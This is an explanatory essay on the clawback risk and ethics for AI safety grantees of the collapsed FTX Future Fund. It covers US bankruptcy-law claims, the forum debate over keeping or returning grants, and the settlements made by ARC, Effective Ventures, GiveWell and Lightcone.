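# Whether AI safety grantees should have set aside or returned FTX Future Fund money

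## What happened to the grants, and could the estate legally take them back?

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money and cryptocurrency to trade. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm called Alameda Research. On 11 November 2022, FTX, Alameda and their affiliates filed for bankruptcy in federal court in Delaware. The filing listed 134 companies seeking the court's protection. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the case, federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses. He denied wrongdoing, but a jury convicted him in November 2023.

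By then, part of the money had left the companies as philanthropy. Bankman-Fried was the most prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them prioritize dangers that could ruin humanity's long-term future, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI that people fail to control. The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, paid for work on those dangers. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's first-year target was a minimum of $100 million in giving, with $1 billion as the upper limit. Its team included the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, and Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, then the other large funder of AI safety.

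The fund gave quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June 2022. Of these, 76 were for work on artificial intelligence, totaling about $20 million. Sixty of those 76 came through "regrantors", outsiders whom the fund had given their own budgets for making grants. Most of the fund's money went to a few large recipients, but 119 of the 262 grants were for less than $50,000. The typical person at risk of a clawback was therefore living on a modest grant and had no lawyer.

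The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy filing. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business behind the fund, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

### How much had the fund paid, and who had paid it?

Published totals differ because they count different things. The $132 million is the June figure. By 1 September the fund said it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune, and one reader of its website reached roughly $190 million by adding about $32 million in separately listed regrants. Press coverage also gave a much lower total of $90 million through the Future Fund, out of $140 million from the wider FTX Foundation. The lower total most plausibly counts money paid rather than promised, since donors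 often spread a grant over years. ProPublica, a newsroom with a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, was still waiting for instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024. A reasonable guess is that the Future Fund promised $160 million to $190 million and had paid about $100 million of it. The estate's lawyers later worked from a longer list of over 1,200 charitable donations by the whole FTX group, according to a passage quoted in the EA Forum post *FTX Examiner Report*.

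The estate could seek to claw back only grants that had already been paid. Grantees still waiting for their money might instead be creditors of the estate if they held a binding agreement, but they would rank behind many others.

The "FTX Future Fund" was also more a label than a legal entity. Some grants came from FTX Foundation, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit also called FTX Philanthropy, Inc. Others came from donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owner recommends the gifts, and some came from trading companies such as Alameda or North Dimension. Alameda and North Dimension were debtor entities, but FTX Foundation was not. The estate's main powers reach only transfers of the debtor's own property, so a grantee had to look at the bank transfer to find out which legal argument applied.

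### Preference claims

Bankruptcy law lets an estate undo, or "avoid", some payments the debtor made before filing, and share the money among creditors. The statute gives this power to a trustee, but in a Chapter 11 reorganisation like FTX's, the company's new management normally exercises it.

A preference claim rests on fairness between creditors. A failing company should not pay one of them in full while the rest get a fraction. Under section 547 of the bankruptcy title of the U.S. Code (2024), the estate has to prove that the payment

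- went to a creditor;
- was for an "antecedent" debt, one the company already owed;
- came while the company was insolvent, which the court presumes for the last 90 days;
- fell within those 90 days, or within a year if the creditor was an insider;
- gave the creditor more than it would have got in a liquidation.

For grants, the difficult requirement of a preference claim is that the payment settled an existing debt. An outright gift settles no debt, so the claim fails however close to the bankruptcy the payment came. An instalment under a signed grant agreement did pay a debt if the agreement bound the donor. Whether a charitable pledge is binding depends on its wording and on contract law, and the fund's paperwork varied with the paying entity.

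A recipient whose payment meets all five elements still has defences, but must prove them. One covers payments made in the ordinary course of both sides' affairs, which might include a regular grantmaker's instalments. Another protects payments exchanged for "new value", which the U.S. Code defines as money or money's worth in goods, services or new credit. A safety researcher's work may be very valuable to the world without adding anything to Alameda's accounts. The law also exempts small transfers, but few grants were below the threshold for business cases, which was $7,575 from April 2022 according to the dollar adjustments in the U.S. Code.

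### Fraudulent transfers

The larger legal risk came from section 548, which covers transfers made in the two years before the filing, back to 11 November 2020. Every Future Fund grant was made in that period.

The estate can try to recover a grant by showing either actual or constructive fraud. Actual fraud means that the debtor made the transfer intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Only the debtor's intent matters here, so a grantee's innocence does not defeat the claim at this stage. Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. It means that the debtor got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time, became insolvent through the transfer, had too little capital left, or was taking on debts it could not expect to pay. A donation by an insolvent company fits this description almost by definition, because if the company gives away $1 million,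 its creditors are $1 million worse off.

Grantees and lawyers on the EA Forum, the online forum where most of the discussion took place, suggested that the company might have received value for its grants, either through grantees' promises to use the money as agreed or through a better reputation. The law's wording gives these arguments little support. For this purpose, the U.S. Code defines value as property, or the satisfaction or securing of a debt, and research for the benefit of humanity is neither.

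The same definition is a problem for the good-faith defence. A recipient may keep what it took "for value and in good faith", but only to the extent that it gave value to the debtor. Under the statute's text, good faith alone is not enough, although some early press comment suggested that anyone who had accepted the money unaware of wrongdoing was safe. A binding pledge hurts a grantee facing a preference claim, but it helps here, because if the debtor truly owed the money, paying it satisfied a debt, and that counts as value. The estate could respond by challenging the pledge, since section 548 lets it avoid obligations as well as payments.

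In 1998, Congress exempted some charitable gifts from the constructive-fraud rule. A contribution to a qualified charity is exempt if it is no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income or is consistent with the donor's past giving. But the definition covers only a contribution "made by a natural person", and FTX and Alameda were companies. Otherwise, the exemption would have given AI safety nonprofits strong protection, though not against a claim of actual fraud. It would not have protected individual researchers, since they were not charities.

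### When the money came through FTX Foundation

A grantee paid by FTX Foundation had received nothing directly from a debtor entity, and in the first days some people on the forum took this to mean the estate could not recover their grants. Section 550, the U.S. Code's *Liability of transferee of avoided transfer*, removes most of that protection. Once the estate avoids (legally undoes) a transfer, it can recover the property or its value from the first recipient or any later one. So the estate would seek to avoid the transfer from, say, Alameda to the Foundation, and then seek to recover the money from the grantee.

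The extra link helps the grantee, though. The estate has to prove its case about the first transfer, and the 90 days run from the date the debtor funded the Foundation, regardless of when the Foundation paid the grantee. A later recipient also has a defence if it took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that the earlier transfer was voidable. Unlike section 548, this provision does not say that the value must have gone to the debtor. A researcher whom the Foundation had engaged to do specified work could argue that the work was the value. It is hard to predict how a court would apply this to charity, but the argument is better than any available to someone Alameda had paid directly.

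The defence also protects people further down the chain of payments. A grantee's employees gave labour for their salaries, so the estate would have very little chance of recovering those wages. One forum commenter applied the same logic to earlier payments. If an FTX employee had put their salary into a donor-advised fund and recommended a grant from it, the employee's work might have ended the estate's claim before the money reached the grantee.

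One remaining risk was substantive consolidation, in which a court merges related entities into a single estate. If a court did this to the Foundation, it could treat the Foundation's grants as payments by the debtor.

### Kovite's guidance, and two periods of two years

Most grantees first learned of this law from a post by Molly Kovite, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, a few days after the filing. She wrote that anyone who had received money from a debtor entity on or after about 11 August 2022 would "probably" be asked at some point to return all or part of it. (Ninety days before the filing was 13 August.) She thought fraudulent transfer claims were less common and harder to prove, and would tend to target larger or irregular payments. She expected the process to be slow and advised people to use the wait. She also disclosed that her husband had received a grant more than 90 days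 before the filing, and that they had stopped committing any more of that money for the time being.

Kovite's word "probably" caused alarm, and one reader replied that lawyers had told him preference claims against grantees were very unlikely. They could both be right, because Kovite explained that she meant a demand letter, which costs the estate's lawyers next to nothing to send, and that the chance of a claim succeeding in court was a separate matter. She also clarified that her 90-day warning did not apply to people paid by FTX Foundation, which was not in the debtor group, at least unless it joined the bankruptcy later. Under section 550, those grantees were still exposed to a more complicated kind of claim.

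The two-year look-back covers payments made before the bankruptcy filing, so the estate can attack those made from 11 November 2020 to 11 November 2022. The deadline for suing is a separate two-year limit. Under section 546 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, the estate must sue within two years of the "order for relief", which in a voluntary bankruptcy is the filing itself. (The appointment of a trustee can extend this deadline, and the closing of the case can cut it short.) The deadline doesn't depend on when a grant was paid, so a grant paid in March 2022 stayed exposed until November 2024, as did one paid the week before the collapse.

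In another post after that date, Kovite wrote that the estate could have sought an extension but appeared not to have done so. Recipients should therefore be safe, she wrote, unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed a tolling agreement, which suspends the deadline. A demand letter does not count as a complaint, and talks that follow it do not suspend the deadline.

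Her notice needs two qualifications. First, Section 550 has its own time limit, one year from the avoidance of the original transfer. On that wording, if the estate had sued FTX Foundation in time and won, it could still have had a year to pursue the Foundation's grantees. Second, the deadline may have been different for grantees abroad. A recipient in New Zealand pointed out that the estate might sue there under local law, which had a six-year limit, though he doubted anyone would hire New Zealand lawyers over a small grant. Another reader had assumed that the estate's home jurisdiction set the deadline. Nobody in the discussion settled which law applied, and for a large grant outside the United States, it was worth paying a lawyer to find out.

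### A $100,000 grant

Suppose a researcher received $100,000, spent $60,000 of it on salary and computing, and had $40,000 left on the day FTX filed.

If Alameda paid the grant on 1 July 2022, 133 days before the filing, the payment falls outside the 90-day preference period and the estate has no preference claim. But it falls well inside the two-year look-back, so the estate can bring a fraudulent transfer claim for the full $100,000. Spending the money in good faith is not in itself a defence. A researcher who sets aside the remaining $40,000 has covered two fifths of the amount the estate could claim.

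If the payment had instead been made on 1 September, 71 days before the filing, the fraudulent transfer claim would be the same. The estate could also bring a preference claim if Alameda was paying an instalment it already owed, but not if the money was a plain gift.

In another version, FTX Foundation pays the researcher with money that Alameda sent it on 1 June, 163 days before the filing. Whether the researcher was paid in July or September no longer matters, because the only transfer by a debtor took place in June, outside the 90 days. The estate has to show that the June transfer was fraudulent and then pursue the researcher as a later recipient. The researcher can respond that they gave value in good faith by doing the work. The sum at stake is still $100,000. In all these versions, the ordinary deadline for the estate's first suit is November 2024.

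The whole grant was therefore legally at risk, though most people were arguing about only the unspent part. In practice the gap was smaller, because the estate had little financial reason to sue an individual for $60,000 that had already been spent.

### Paying early could mean paying twice

Some grantees wanted to get rid of the money immediately, for moral as much as legal reasons. In December 2022 the estate announced a procedure for voluntary returns. *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, a notice on the EA Forum, called the procedure potentially useful but warned grantees to get a proper release of claims in exchange for the money. Without one, a grantee who returned the unspent $40,000 of a $100,000 grant could later face a demand for the other $60,000, or a second claim over the same grant. Section 550 limits the estate to a single satisfaction for each avoided transfer, but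 a grantee would have to invoke that rule in a dispute, which a signed release is meant to prevent.

Giving the money to somebody else was worse. Several politicians had passed their FTX donations on to charity. The Block's *FTX debtors want political donations returned by end of the month* reported that the estate warned recipients in February 2023 that doing so would not stop it from seeking the same amount from them. The same warning applied to a grantee who considered paying FTX's customers directly or forwarding the grant to a cause with a better claim to it. The grantee would no longer have the $40,000, but the estate could still pursue its claim. Until the estate offered terms or the deadline passed, the legally cautious course was to leave the money where it was.

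### Would a grantee who paid get the money back?

In 2024 an anonymous member of an organisation that the estate's lawyers had contacted argued that a sensible estate would not bother to claw back grants. They reasoned that someone who returns a clawed-back payment becomes a creditor for the same amount, and FTX estimated in its reorganisation plan that general unsecured creditors would recover more than they were owed. On this reasoning, a grantee who returned $100,000 would eventually receive at least $100,000 back.

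The argument has a basis in the statute. Section 502, the U.S. Code's *Allowance of claims or interests*, bars the claims of anyone who still holds a recoverable payment. If the holder returns the payment, any resulting claim ranks as if it had existed before the bankruptcy. But the section does not create a claim where none existed. The anonymous author had relied on answers from the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another forum member noticed that those answers included the decisive exception, for recipients who gave nothing in exchange for the payment.

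Courts have applied that exception even to people with a more sympathetic case than a donee, such as a seller who had delivered goods. In the Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re Walldesign, Inc* (2018), the owner of a construction company had used a company cheque for $5,928.66 to buy oak barrels for his family's vineyard. The barrel seller had to return the money as a fraudulent transfer, and then filed a claim for the same sum. The panel upheld the refusal of that claim because the company had received nothing and had never owed the seller anything. The decision is not binding precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit, and the panel reviewed only a refusal to reconsider, but it relied on a line of New York bankruptcy decisions to the same effect.

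The anonymous author answered that Alameda in 2022 had valued the work it paid for, and that a judge might think it silly to take money from a charity when the plan would pass it on to the government as fines. That could help in settlement talks, but it does not create a right to repayment. The creditor's argument is strongest for a grantee who returns an instalment that a debtor entity really owed, because undoing the payment revives the debt. If the money was a gift, there is no debt to revive, so a grantee who returns it loses the $100,000.

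## Was it right to keep the money, set it aside or give it back?

The law gave most grantees a reason to wait before paying anyone, but it did not settle what they owed FTX's customers. Grantees began arguing about that the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?*, sawyer (2022) raised the question on the EA Forum before the basic facts were known, reasoning that people holding the money would be tempted to find reasons to keep it. If the money turned out to have an immoral source, sawyer expected to return the share held by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers, even if that meant cancelling projects. BERI later returned the money, according to the title of a forum notice, *BERI returns all FTX funds*.

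### Would the money do more good with grantees?

Brad West argued most bluntly for keeping the money. He said that a dollar given to a well-chosen grantee does far more good than one returned to the average FTX customer, and that grantees had done nothing wrong. He thought they should give money back only if the law required it, and that cutting off important work to pay an unenforceable debt would itself be immoral.

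Ruby, another forum member, replied that this was not very different from the reasoning that leads someone to commit fraud. If a thief robbed a bank and passed on the cash, Ruby would not feel good about using it, even for a worthy purpose and even if the law allowed it. West answered that fraud destroys the trust that lets strangers deal with each other, so it is almost always wrong when the consequences are counted honestly, but that an innocent person who keeps a grant deceives nobody.

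That does separate keeping the money from stealing it. But a commenter called Jason raised an objection that did not depend on trust. He argued that if someone steals a car and gives it to a friend, the car still belongs to its owner. Having a better use for the car doesn't entitle the friend to keep it, and anyone who knowingly keeps it is prolonging the theft. Jason also asked the grantees' defenders whether, if they thought it acceptable to cut a customer's savings to $50,000 so that a project could continue, they had first cut their own savings to $50,000.

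West called this well argued but did not change his mind. Jason's argument still seems stronger to me. West's depends on somebody judging that a project is worth more than a customer's claim, and in practice the people holding the money would make that judgment. Jaime Sevilla added that returning the money would give effective altruists a reason to scrutinize future donors more closely. West doubted that letting a few grants stand would encourage anyone to repeat such a disaster.

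### When does a grant stop being stolen money?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked where a duty to give the money back would end. FTX paid the Future Fund, which paid grantees, who paid landlords and grocers. Should a grantee ask the landlord for the rent back? Miller generally opposed the idea that money stays morally tainted more than one step from the wrongdoer.

Jason replied that the number of steps is irrelevant. A stolen car is still stolen after three members of a family have passed it along. The duty to return property ends when someone gives fair value for it without reason to suspect it, as a landlord does by providing a month's housing in exchange for rent. Jason said the duty also ends for money a grantee has irrevocably committed. If a conference organiser had already signed contracts, returning the grant would leave them with a real loss, and one innocent party has to bear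 the loss either way. An organiser who had only been looking forward to holding the conference would be disappointed, but would have lost nothing of their own.

This looks like the good-faith defence in bankruptcy law, but that defence depends mostly on what the debtor received, while Jason's test also depends on what the grantee gave up.

Jason thought the duty did not apply to a grant that was honest when FTX made it, because later crimes could not turn it into stolen property. The duty therefore depended on when FTX began misusing customers' money. In November 2022, several people on the forum guessed that this was as late as the middle of that year. By December, prosecutors and regulators were alleging a fraud that went back to the company's beginnings, which would mean that no Future Fund grant met Jason's condition.

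Miller's other doubts were practical. Customers and investors had lost perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion, and he thought grantees might return a thousandth of that. Grantees also had no account to send the money to, and they risked paying twice and owing tax on income they had given away. Jason answered that the fund's total grants, which people estimated at $200 million, could make a real difference to smaller customers in hardship. Miller's points are good reasons not to send the money anywhere yet, but they don't justify spending it.

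### Did grantees sell a service or receive a gift?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, worried that conscientious people would ruin themselves to make amends. On 12 November he argued that grantees who had done their work could keep the money, just as an electricity company that had supplied FTX could, or a plumber who had fixed a toilet at its offices. Grantees had sold "utilons", forum slang for units of good done, and many had accepted lower pay to do it, he said. Miami had sold FTX the naming rights to a sports arena for $135 million, and he thought the city would laugh at a demand to give all of it back. He suspected that people were picking on grantees because kind people are easier to shame.

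Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. First, someone who could no longer do the promised work might return part of the money, after keeping enough for a month's job search, and only once it was clear that the money would reach customers. Second, because FTX's founders had claimed to be getting rich in order to do good, people who wanted to do good had a reason to refuse the proceeds, so that the next person tempted to steal for a cause would expect to gain nothing by it. Yudkowsky accepted this second argument as valid, but thought grantees facing hardship could leave it to richer people to refuse the money. He also doubted that FTX's leaders had really acted for the good of the world, and thought pride and an unwillingness to admit a large trading loss were a more likely explanation.

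An anonymous critic from outside effective altruism rejected the comparison between grantees and tradespeople. The critic argued that a janitor who scrubbed FTX's toilets had provided a service, while a grantee had received a gift, like a university whose donor pays for a stadium. The university has to build the stadium, but the donor gets no economic benefit. The critic first demanded that grantees return every dollar. When others asked about people who had already spent their grants, the critic conceded that full repayment would be ideal but unrealistic, and asked only for the unspent money.

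The critic was right that FTX got nothing it could use to repay customers. But a researcher who has worked for six months on a grant has given up six months' pay from somebody else, even if the grant is called a gift. In a later discussion, another commenter used this point to distinguish individuals from charities. If a fraudster gives a cancer charity $500,000 and the charity spends it on cancer research, the charity has done what it exists to do and is hardly worse off. Repaying the money might leave it roughly where it would have been without the fraudster. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore works well for an independent researcher's salary but much less well for an organisation's budget.

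### Money for work not yet done

Matthew H, also an outsider, noticed that Yudkowsky had written mainly about people who had already done the work, yet the forum's FAQ was quoting him to anyone who felt bad about holding FTX money. In *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* (2022), he argued that unspent money was a much simpler case: if taking it from customers was wrong, returning whatever remained must be right. Grantees could not carry on with a plan agreed with Bankman-Fried's representatives, he wrote, because FTX had no right to make the agreement. He thought they should keep the money in an ordinary deposit account until it was claimed through the bankruptcy court's process, and should not invest it, since nobody had given them permission to risk it.

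A grantee who had done research on the promise of an FTX grant, most of which never arrived, thought it was wrong to distinguish between money that had been spent and money that hadn't. If two researchers finish the same work, and one spends the grant on food while the other lives on savings and leaves it in the bank, both have earned the money equally. The grantee also thought it unreasonable to expect an academic lab to abandon a project halfway because of where its grant had come from.

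The reply was that by "unspent" most people meant "payment for labor not yet performed or for expenses that can be avoided". Under this definition, a researcher's savings from pay for finished work don't count as unspent. The comparison with ordinary business also then counts against the lab. If FTX had paid for years of stadium naming in advance, the stadium's owners could not keep all the money just because they were still willing to display the sign. An electricity company can charge for the power it has supplied, but that doesn't entitle it to keep a deposit for next winter. I find this the most useful argument on the forum because it accepts Yudkowsky's premise and still reaches Matthew H's conclusion.

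Another commenter defended the rule with the example of a failing restaurant. The owner would rather give the remaining money to his church than to his suppliers, lender or staff, so he keeps donating until the restaurant closes. If the church could always keep such gifts, anyone about to go bankrupt could give away money they owed to creditors, and people would be less willing to extend credit.

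Some grantees feared that returned money would go to lawyers, to the government of the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, or to investment firms that were buying customers' claims for 5 to 8 cents on the dollar, rather than to the victims. Matthew H replied that people holding other people's money should not second-guess the official process, and that a firm that had bought a claim was now its rightful owner. The grantee who had objected to the spent/unspent distinction accepted that the firm had a legal right to the money, but not that it had the same moral claim as the original customer, since a customer who has already sold gains nothing when the buyer is paid. That seems correct, though customers who had not yet sold could still benefit. This objection is a reason for grantees to hold the money until they can see who will receive it.

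Matthew H had also suggested writing to FTX's new chief executive to say that the funds were safe. Yudkowsky answered in capital letters that nobody should follow such advice unless it came from a lawyer, and Matthew H withdrew it. A grantee who wrote that the whole grant belonged to creditors would give the estate evidence for claiming the part already spent, and grantees can set money aside without announcing it.

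### What if only part of the money was stolen?

A commenter replying to Matthew H questioned whether all of each grant was stolen money. The commenter wrote that FTX and Alameda had also done legitimate business, and that the estate might recover most of the customers' losses elsewhere. In that case, the commenter suggested, it might be fair for every grantee to return a fraction, such as 20 percent.

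The same commenter pointed out that "unspent" is hard to measure. Suppose an organisation had $3 million, received another $1 million from FTX, and had $2 million left a year later. It could say it had spent all of the FTX money, or none of it. The commenter leaned towards half, since the organisation had spent half of the combined $4 million, but admitted that doing the same calculation month by month could give a different answer.

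Matthew H answered that FTX had probably mixed customers' deposits with its own money from the start, so there was never a separate pool of honest profit to give away. The later charges support him. The 20 percent proposal has the advantage of spreading the cost instead of leaving it all with people who happened to spend slowly. But people would have to hand back wages they had earned, and nobody in 2022 could have known the right percentage. Meanwhile, the commenter advised grantees to avoid spending the money where they could, which is close to what Matthew H wanted.

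### The positions applied to one grant

A hypothetical researcher had a $50,000 grant. By the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the researcher had spent $30,000 on finished work, committed $10,000 to rent under a signed lease, and still had $10,000 uncommitted. The table does not cover what the law might require.

| Position | $30,000 for finished work | $10,000 committed to rent | $10,000 untouched |
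|---|---|---|---|
| West | Keep | Keep | Keep, and use it for the project |
| Miller | Keep | Keep | Wait for the courts |
| Jason | Keep | Keep if the lease is binding | Return, if FTX took it from customers |
| Yudkowsky | Keep | Keep if the work will go ahead, or if needed during a job search | Keep if the work will go ahead; otherwise perhaps return it |
| Matthew H | Keep | Set aside, on a strict reading | Set aside for the estate |
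| Anonymous critic | Keep, after first demanding it back | Return, on a strict reading | Return |

The proposal to return 20 percent doesn't fit these columns. It would cost the researcher $10,000 however much was left in the bank.

Everyone in the table would ultimately let the researcher keep the $30,000. Only West would have the researcher simply keep spending the untouched $10,000. Yudkowsky would allow it if the researcher still meant to do the work, but I think the comparison with a supplier paid in advance defeats his argument. Most of the others would have been satisfied, at least for a while, if the researcher had left the $10,000 unspent.

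The rent is harder to judge. One grantee in sawyer's thread had no other job and was living on the grant, and another commenter thought people in that position should have a few months to find new income. RavenclawPrefect answered that there was hardship on both sides, and guessed that losing $10,000 would hurt the typical FTX customer more than the typical grantee. Jason would have let grantees keep the bare minimum needed to avoid real hardship, but would not have given them extra time to find a job they liked. By that standard, the researcher could keep money for a lease they had signed in good faith and could not get out of, but not money they only planned to spend on renting the same flat.

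Setting money aside left some grantees "practically destitute" because they were afraid to spend the plentiful funds they had in the bank, according to *Insurance against FTX clawbacks*, a forum post by someone reviewing requests for emergency funding. The post suggested that a grantee with $20,000 could pay an insurer $5,000 to cover any clawback and spend the remaining $15,000 freely. A reader objected that if the estate pursued one grantee it would probably pursue many, so the insurer would face many claims at once. Insurance also would not have helped grantees who thought the money belonged to FTX's customers.

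### Leftover money that nobody reclaims

In *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* (2025), Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, says she received two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 and had about a fifth of the money left when FTX collapsed. She waited to hear from the estate, but it never asked for the money back. She received only one email, which she took for a scam. After the deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024, everyone she knew was keeping their money. She kept imagining having to explain to a stranger why she had done the same, and none of her reasons sounded good.

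She takes Yudkowsky's exception about deterrence as her main rule. She argues that modern prosperity depends on people being able to trust each other with money, so thieves must not benefit from theft. For most thieves, taking the money away is enough. But FTX's executives had stolen at least partly to fund projects they believed in, so in her view the leftover money should not fund those projects either. Her regrantor had already agreed to anything reasonable, so she could easily have charged new research to the grant, but she decided that this would give the thieves what they had wanted.

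She defined "spent" generously, including tax due on the grant and an acquaintance's costs in moving home after quitting a job and changing countries for FTX-funded work. She thought that people in her own position had a strong obligation to give up whatever they had not spent, but that nobody should ruin their life over it. She was a freelancer with savings and was used to projects ending suddenly, and she thought any praise should go to the earlier choices that had made her decision easy.

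Her first choice was to pay the victims, but the estate did not answer months of emails. She argued that further repayment still made sense even though customers were by then due to get back about 120 percent of their claims, because the estate had valued those claims at November 2022 prices and bitcoin had since risen sixfold. By her figures, a customer who had kept one bitcoin at FTX would get back enough to buy about a fifth of one.

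Next she tried to support investigative reporting on crypto, but the one journalist she rated highly would not accept a large donation. She then looked for a charity that FTX had shown no interest in and where she knew nobody, and in October 2025 she sent the money to Feeding America, which supplies food banks. She admitted that it might not be the most effective choice. West's objection is stronger here than it was in 2022, since no customer received anything and she had deliberately passed over causes she cared about. But the alternative was for her, as the person holding the money, to decide that her own work deserved it.

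A grantee who commented on Kovite's notice about the deadline, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, gave away more, donating the entire grant once the deadline had passed. They thought it had probably been too small for the estate to pursue. The money went to the top charities fund run by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty. Elizabeth's rule would have let the grantee keep whatever they had earned. It might also have ruled out both recipients, because she believed another branch of the FTX Foundation had probably given to global development.

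## What did the estate recover, and what did grantees do?

In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. According to the examiner's report that year, the estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, first pursued the largest of more than 1,200 charitable gifts, then the next-largest group, and then worked with a second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, on smaller ones. Sullivan & Cromwell concluded that recovering the smallest gifts would probably cost more than it brought in. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them.

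That works out to up to $1.4 million per nonprofit, far more than the typical Future Fund grant. Grantees did not know the cut-off for the smallest gifts, and many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for money. Suing any one of them would have made little financial sense. One forum commenter put the fees of the estate's senior lawyers at $2,000 an hour. At that rate, a $30,000 grant would have paid for fifteen hours of their work.

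Some researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to ABI's summary of a Reuters report. Most did so privately. The actions of organisations with larger grants are better documented.

### Repayment in full

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, had received $1.25 million from FTX Foundation. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it believed the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It promised to set aside the full amount until it could see how to return it responsibly, but said it might change its mind if something unexpected happened, such as customers and creditors being made whole.

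ARC called returning its grant an easy decision, because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had worse fundraising prospects and had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 ARC returned the grant to the estate, less its legal and administrative expenses.

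BERI also returned FTX money. According to its notice on the EA Forum, the repayment resulted from settlement proceedings, so BERI had taken the cautious course of agreeing terms with the estate before paying. The notice's title refers to "all FTX funds", but the text gives no amount. The only commenter thought the decision was good both ethically and strategically.

The largest of these repayments came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that housed many effective altruist projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and FTX Foundation in 2022. The British charity's spokesperson confirmed in Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s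 estate* (2024) that its share was $4.3 million. Both charities had settled by January 2024, so their payments presumably make up more than a third of the examiner's $70 million.

The American charity agreed to repay 100 percent of the money it received in 2022, and in return the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. The settlement therefore cost the charity about 89 percent of all it had ever received from FTX. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, posted the court papers on the forum, where one commenter wrote that the charity most probably saw no workable defence for the 2022 payments. Another possibility was that it expected to do better in court but thought the damage to its reputation would outweigh the savings. The estate's claim to the 2018 money was much weaker, because those payments were more than four years old when FTX filed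 for bankruptcy and it would have been harder to prove that Alameda was already insolvent.

Effective Ventures said a practical benefit of settling was that its projects could raise money without donors fearing that their gifts would go to the estate. All the money it paid had either come from FTX originally or been allocated to the settlement with the original donor's knowledge and support. Effective Ventures did not name a donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. FTX had meant most of the money it gave the American charity for CEA and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and another $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. Effective Ventures said none of its projects would have to contribute anything more, though whoever supplied the money that had not come from FTX had that much less to give elsewhere.

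In the settlement papers, the estate also told the court that it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients whom the American charity had funded with FTX money, and that they might have defences the charity lacked. One commenter warned against reading too much into this, since lawyers routinely mention such possibilities when they ask a judge to approve a settlement.

### Repayment in part

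GiveWell, the charity evaluator, had a harder problem than ARC because it no longer had the money. It had received $1.5 million from FTX through an intermediary, the New Ventures Fund, and had passed it all on to its recommended charities in May 2022. According to GiveWell's account of the settlement, it cooperated with the estate, which proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half of the grant, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and in exchange the settlement protected the charities from a clawback.

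Lightcone Infrastructure took a more combative approach. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where much early writing on AI safety appeared, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Its FTX money went through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for workshops on reasoning, which received donations on Lightcone's behalf as its fiscal sponsor. Lightcone openly discussed the risk of a clawback when it appealed for donations in 2023. A reader warned that doing so in public might encourage a lawsuit. Lightcone replied that it had thought about this for a few hours, consulted CFAR, and decided to be open anyway. It also said it was willing to refuse repayment if somebody made an "extortive" demand.

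The estate sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, lists CFAR, Lightcone, FTX Foundation and the company that owned the hotel as defendants. The Foundation was probably named because some of the money had passed through it.

Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reported that the estate wanted $4.9 million, made up of a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers totaling $2.9 million. The estate also said FTX had lent $1 million for the deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven, and never got it back. According to the estate, CFAR ignored its messages for months in 2023 and responded only after the estate filed a motion for disclosure that October.

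Habryka responded in the press that "no FTX funds were used" to buy the property. He said the escrow company, which held money for the buyer and seller until the sale went through, had been trying to return the $1 million to FTX, and that Lightcone had never had any of it. The two accounts conflict less than the headline suggests, because FTX could have sent a deposit that the buyer did not use. By the estate's own figures, only that $1 million was specifically for the hotel, which cost $16.5 million. Lightcone later said FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively but had never given it money directly for the campus. None of this was a defence to the claim for the other $4.9 million.

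The case was settled without a judge having to decide it. In June 2024 the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond, and by early July the defendants had filed no formal answer. Lightcone Infrastructure said in its fundraising appeal at the end of the year that it had settled for $1.7 million, around half of its FTX funding, and had spent another 15 percent of that funding on legal fees. That puts its FTX funding at about $3.4 million. The estate's figure of $4.9 million may be higher because it covered everything paid to CFAR.

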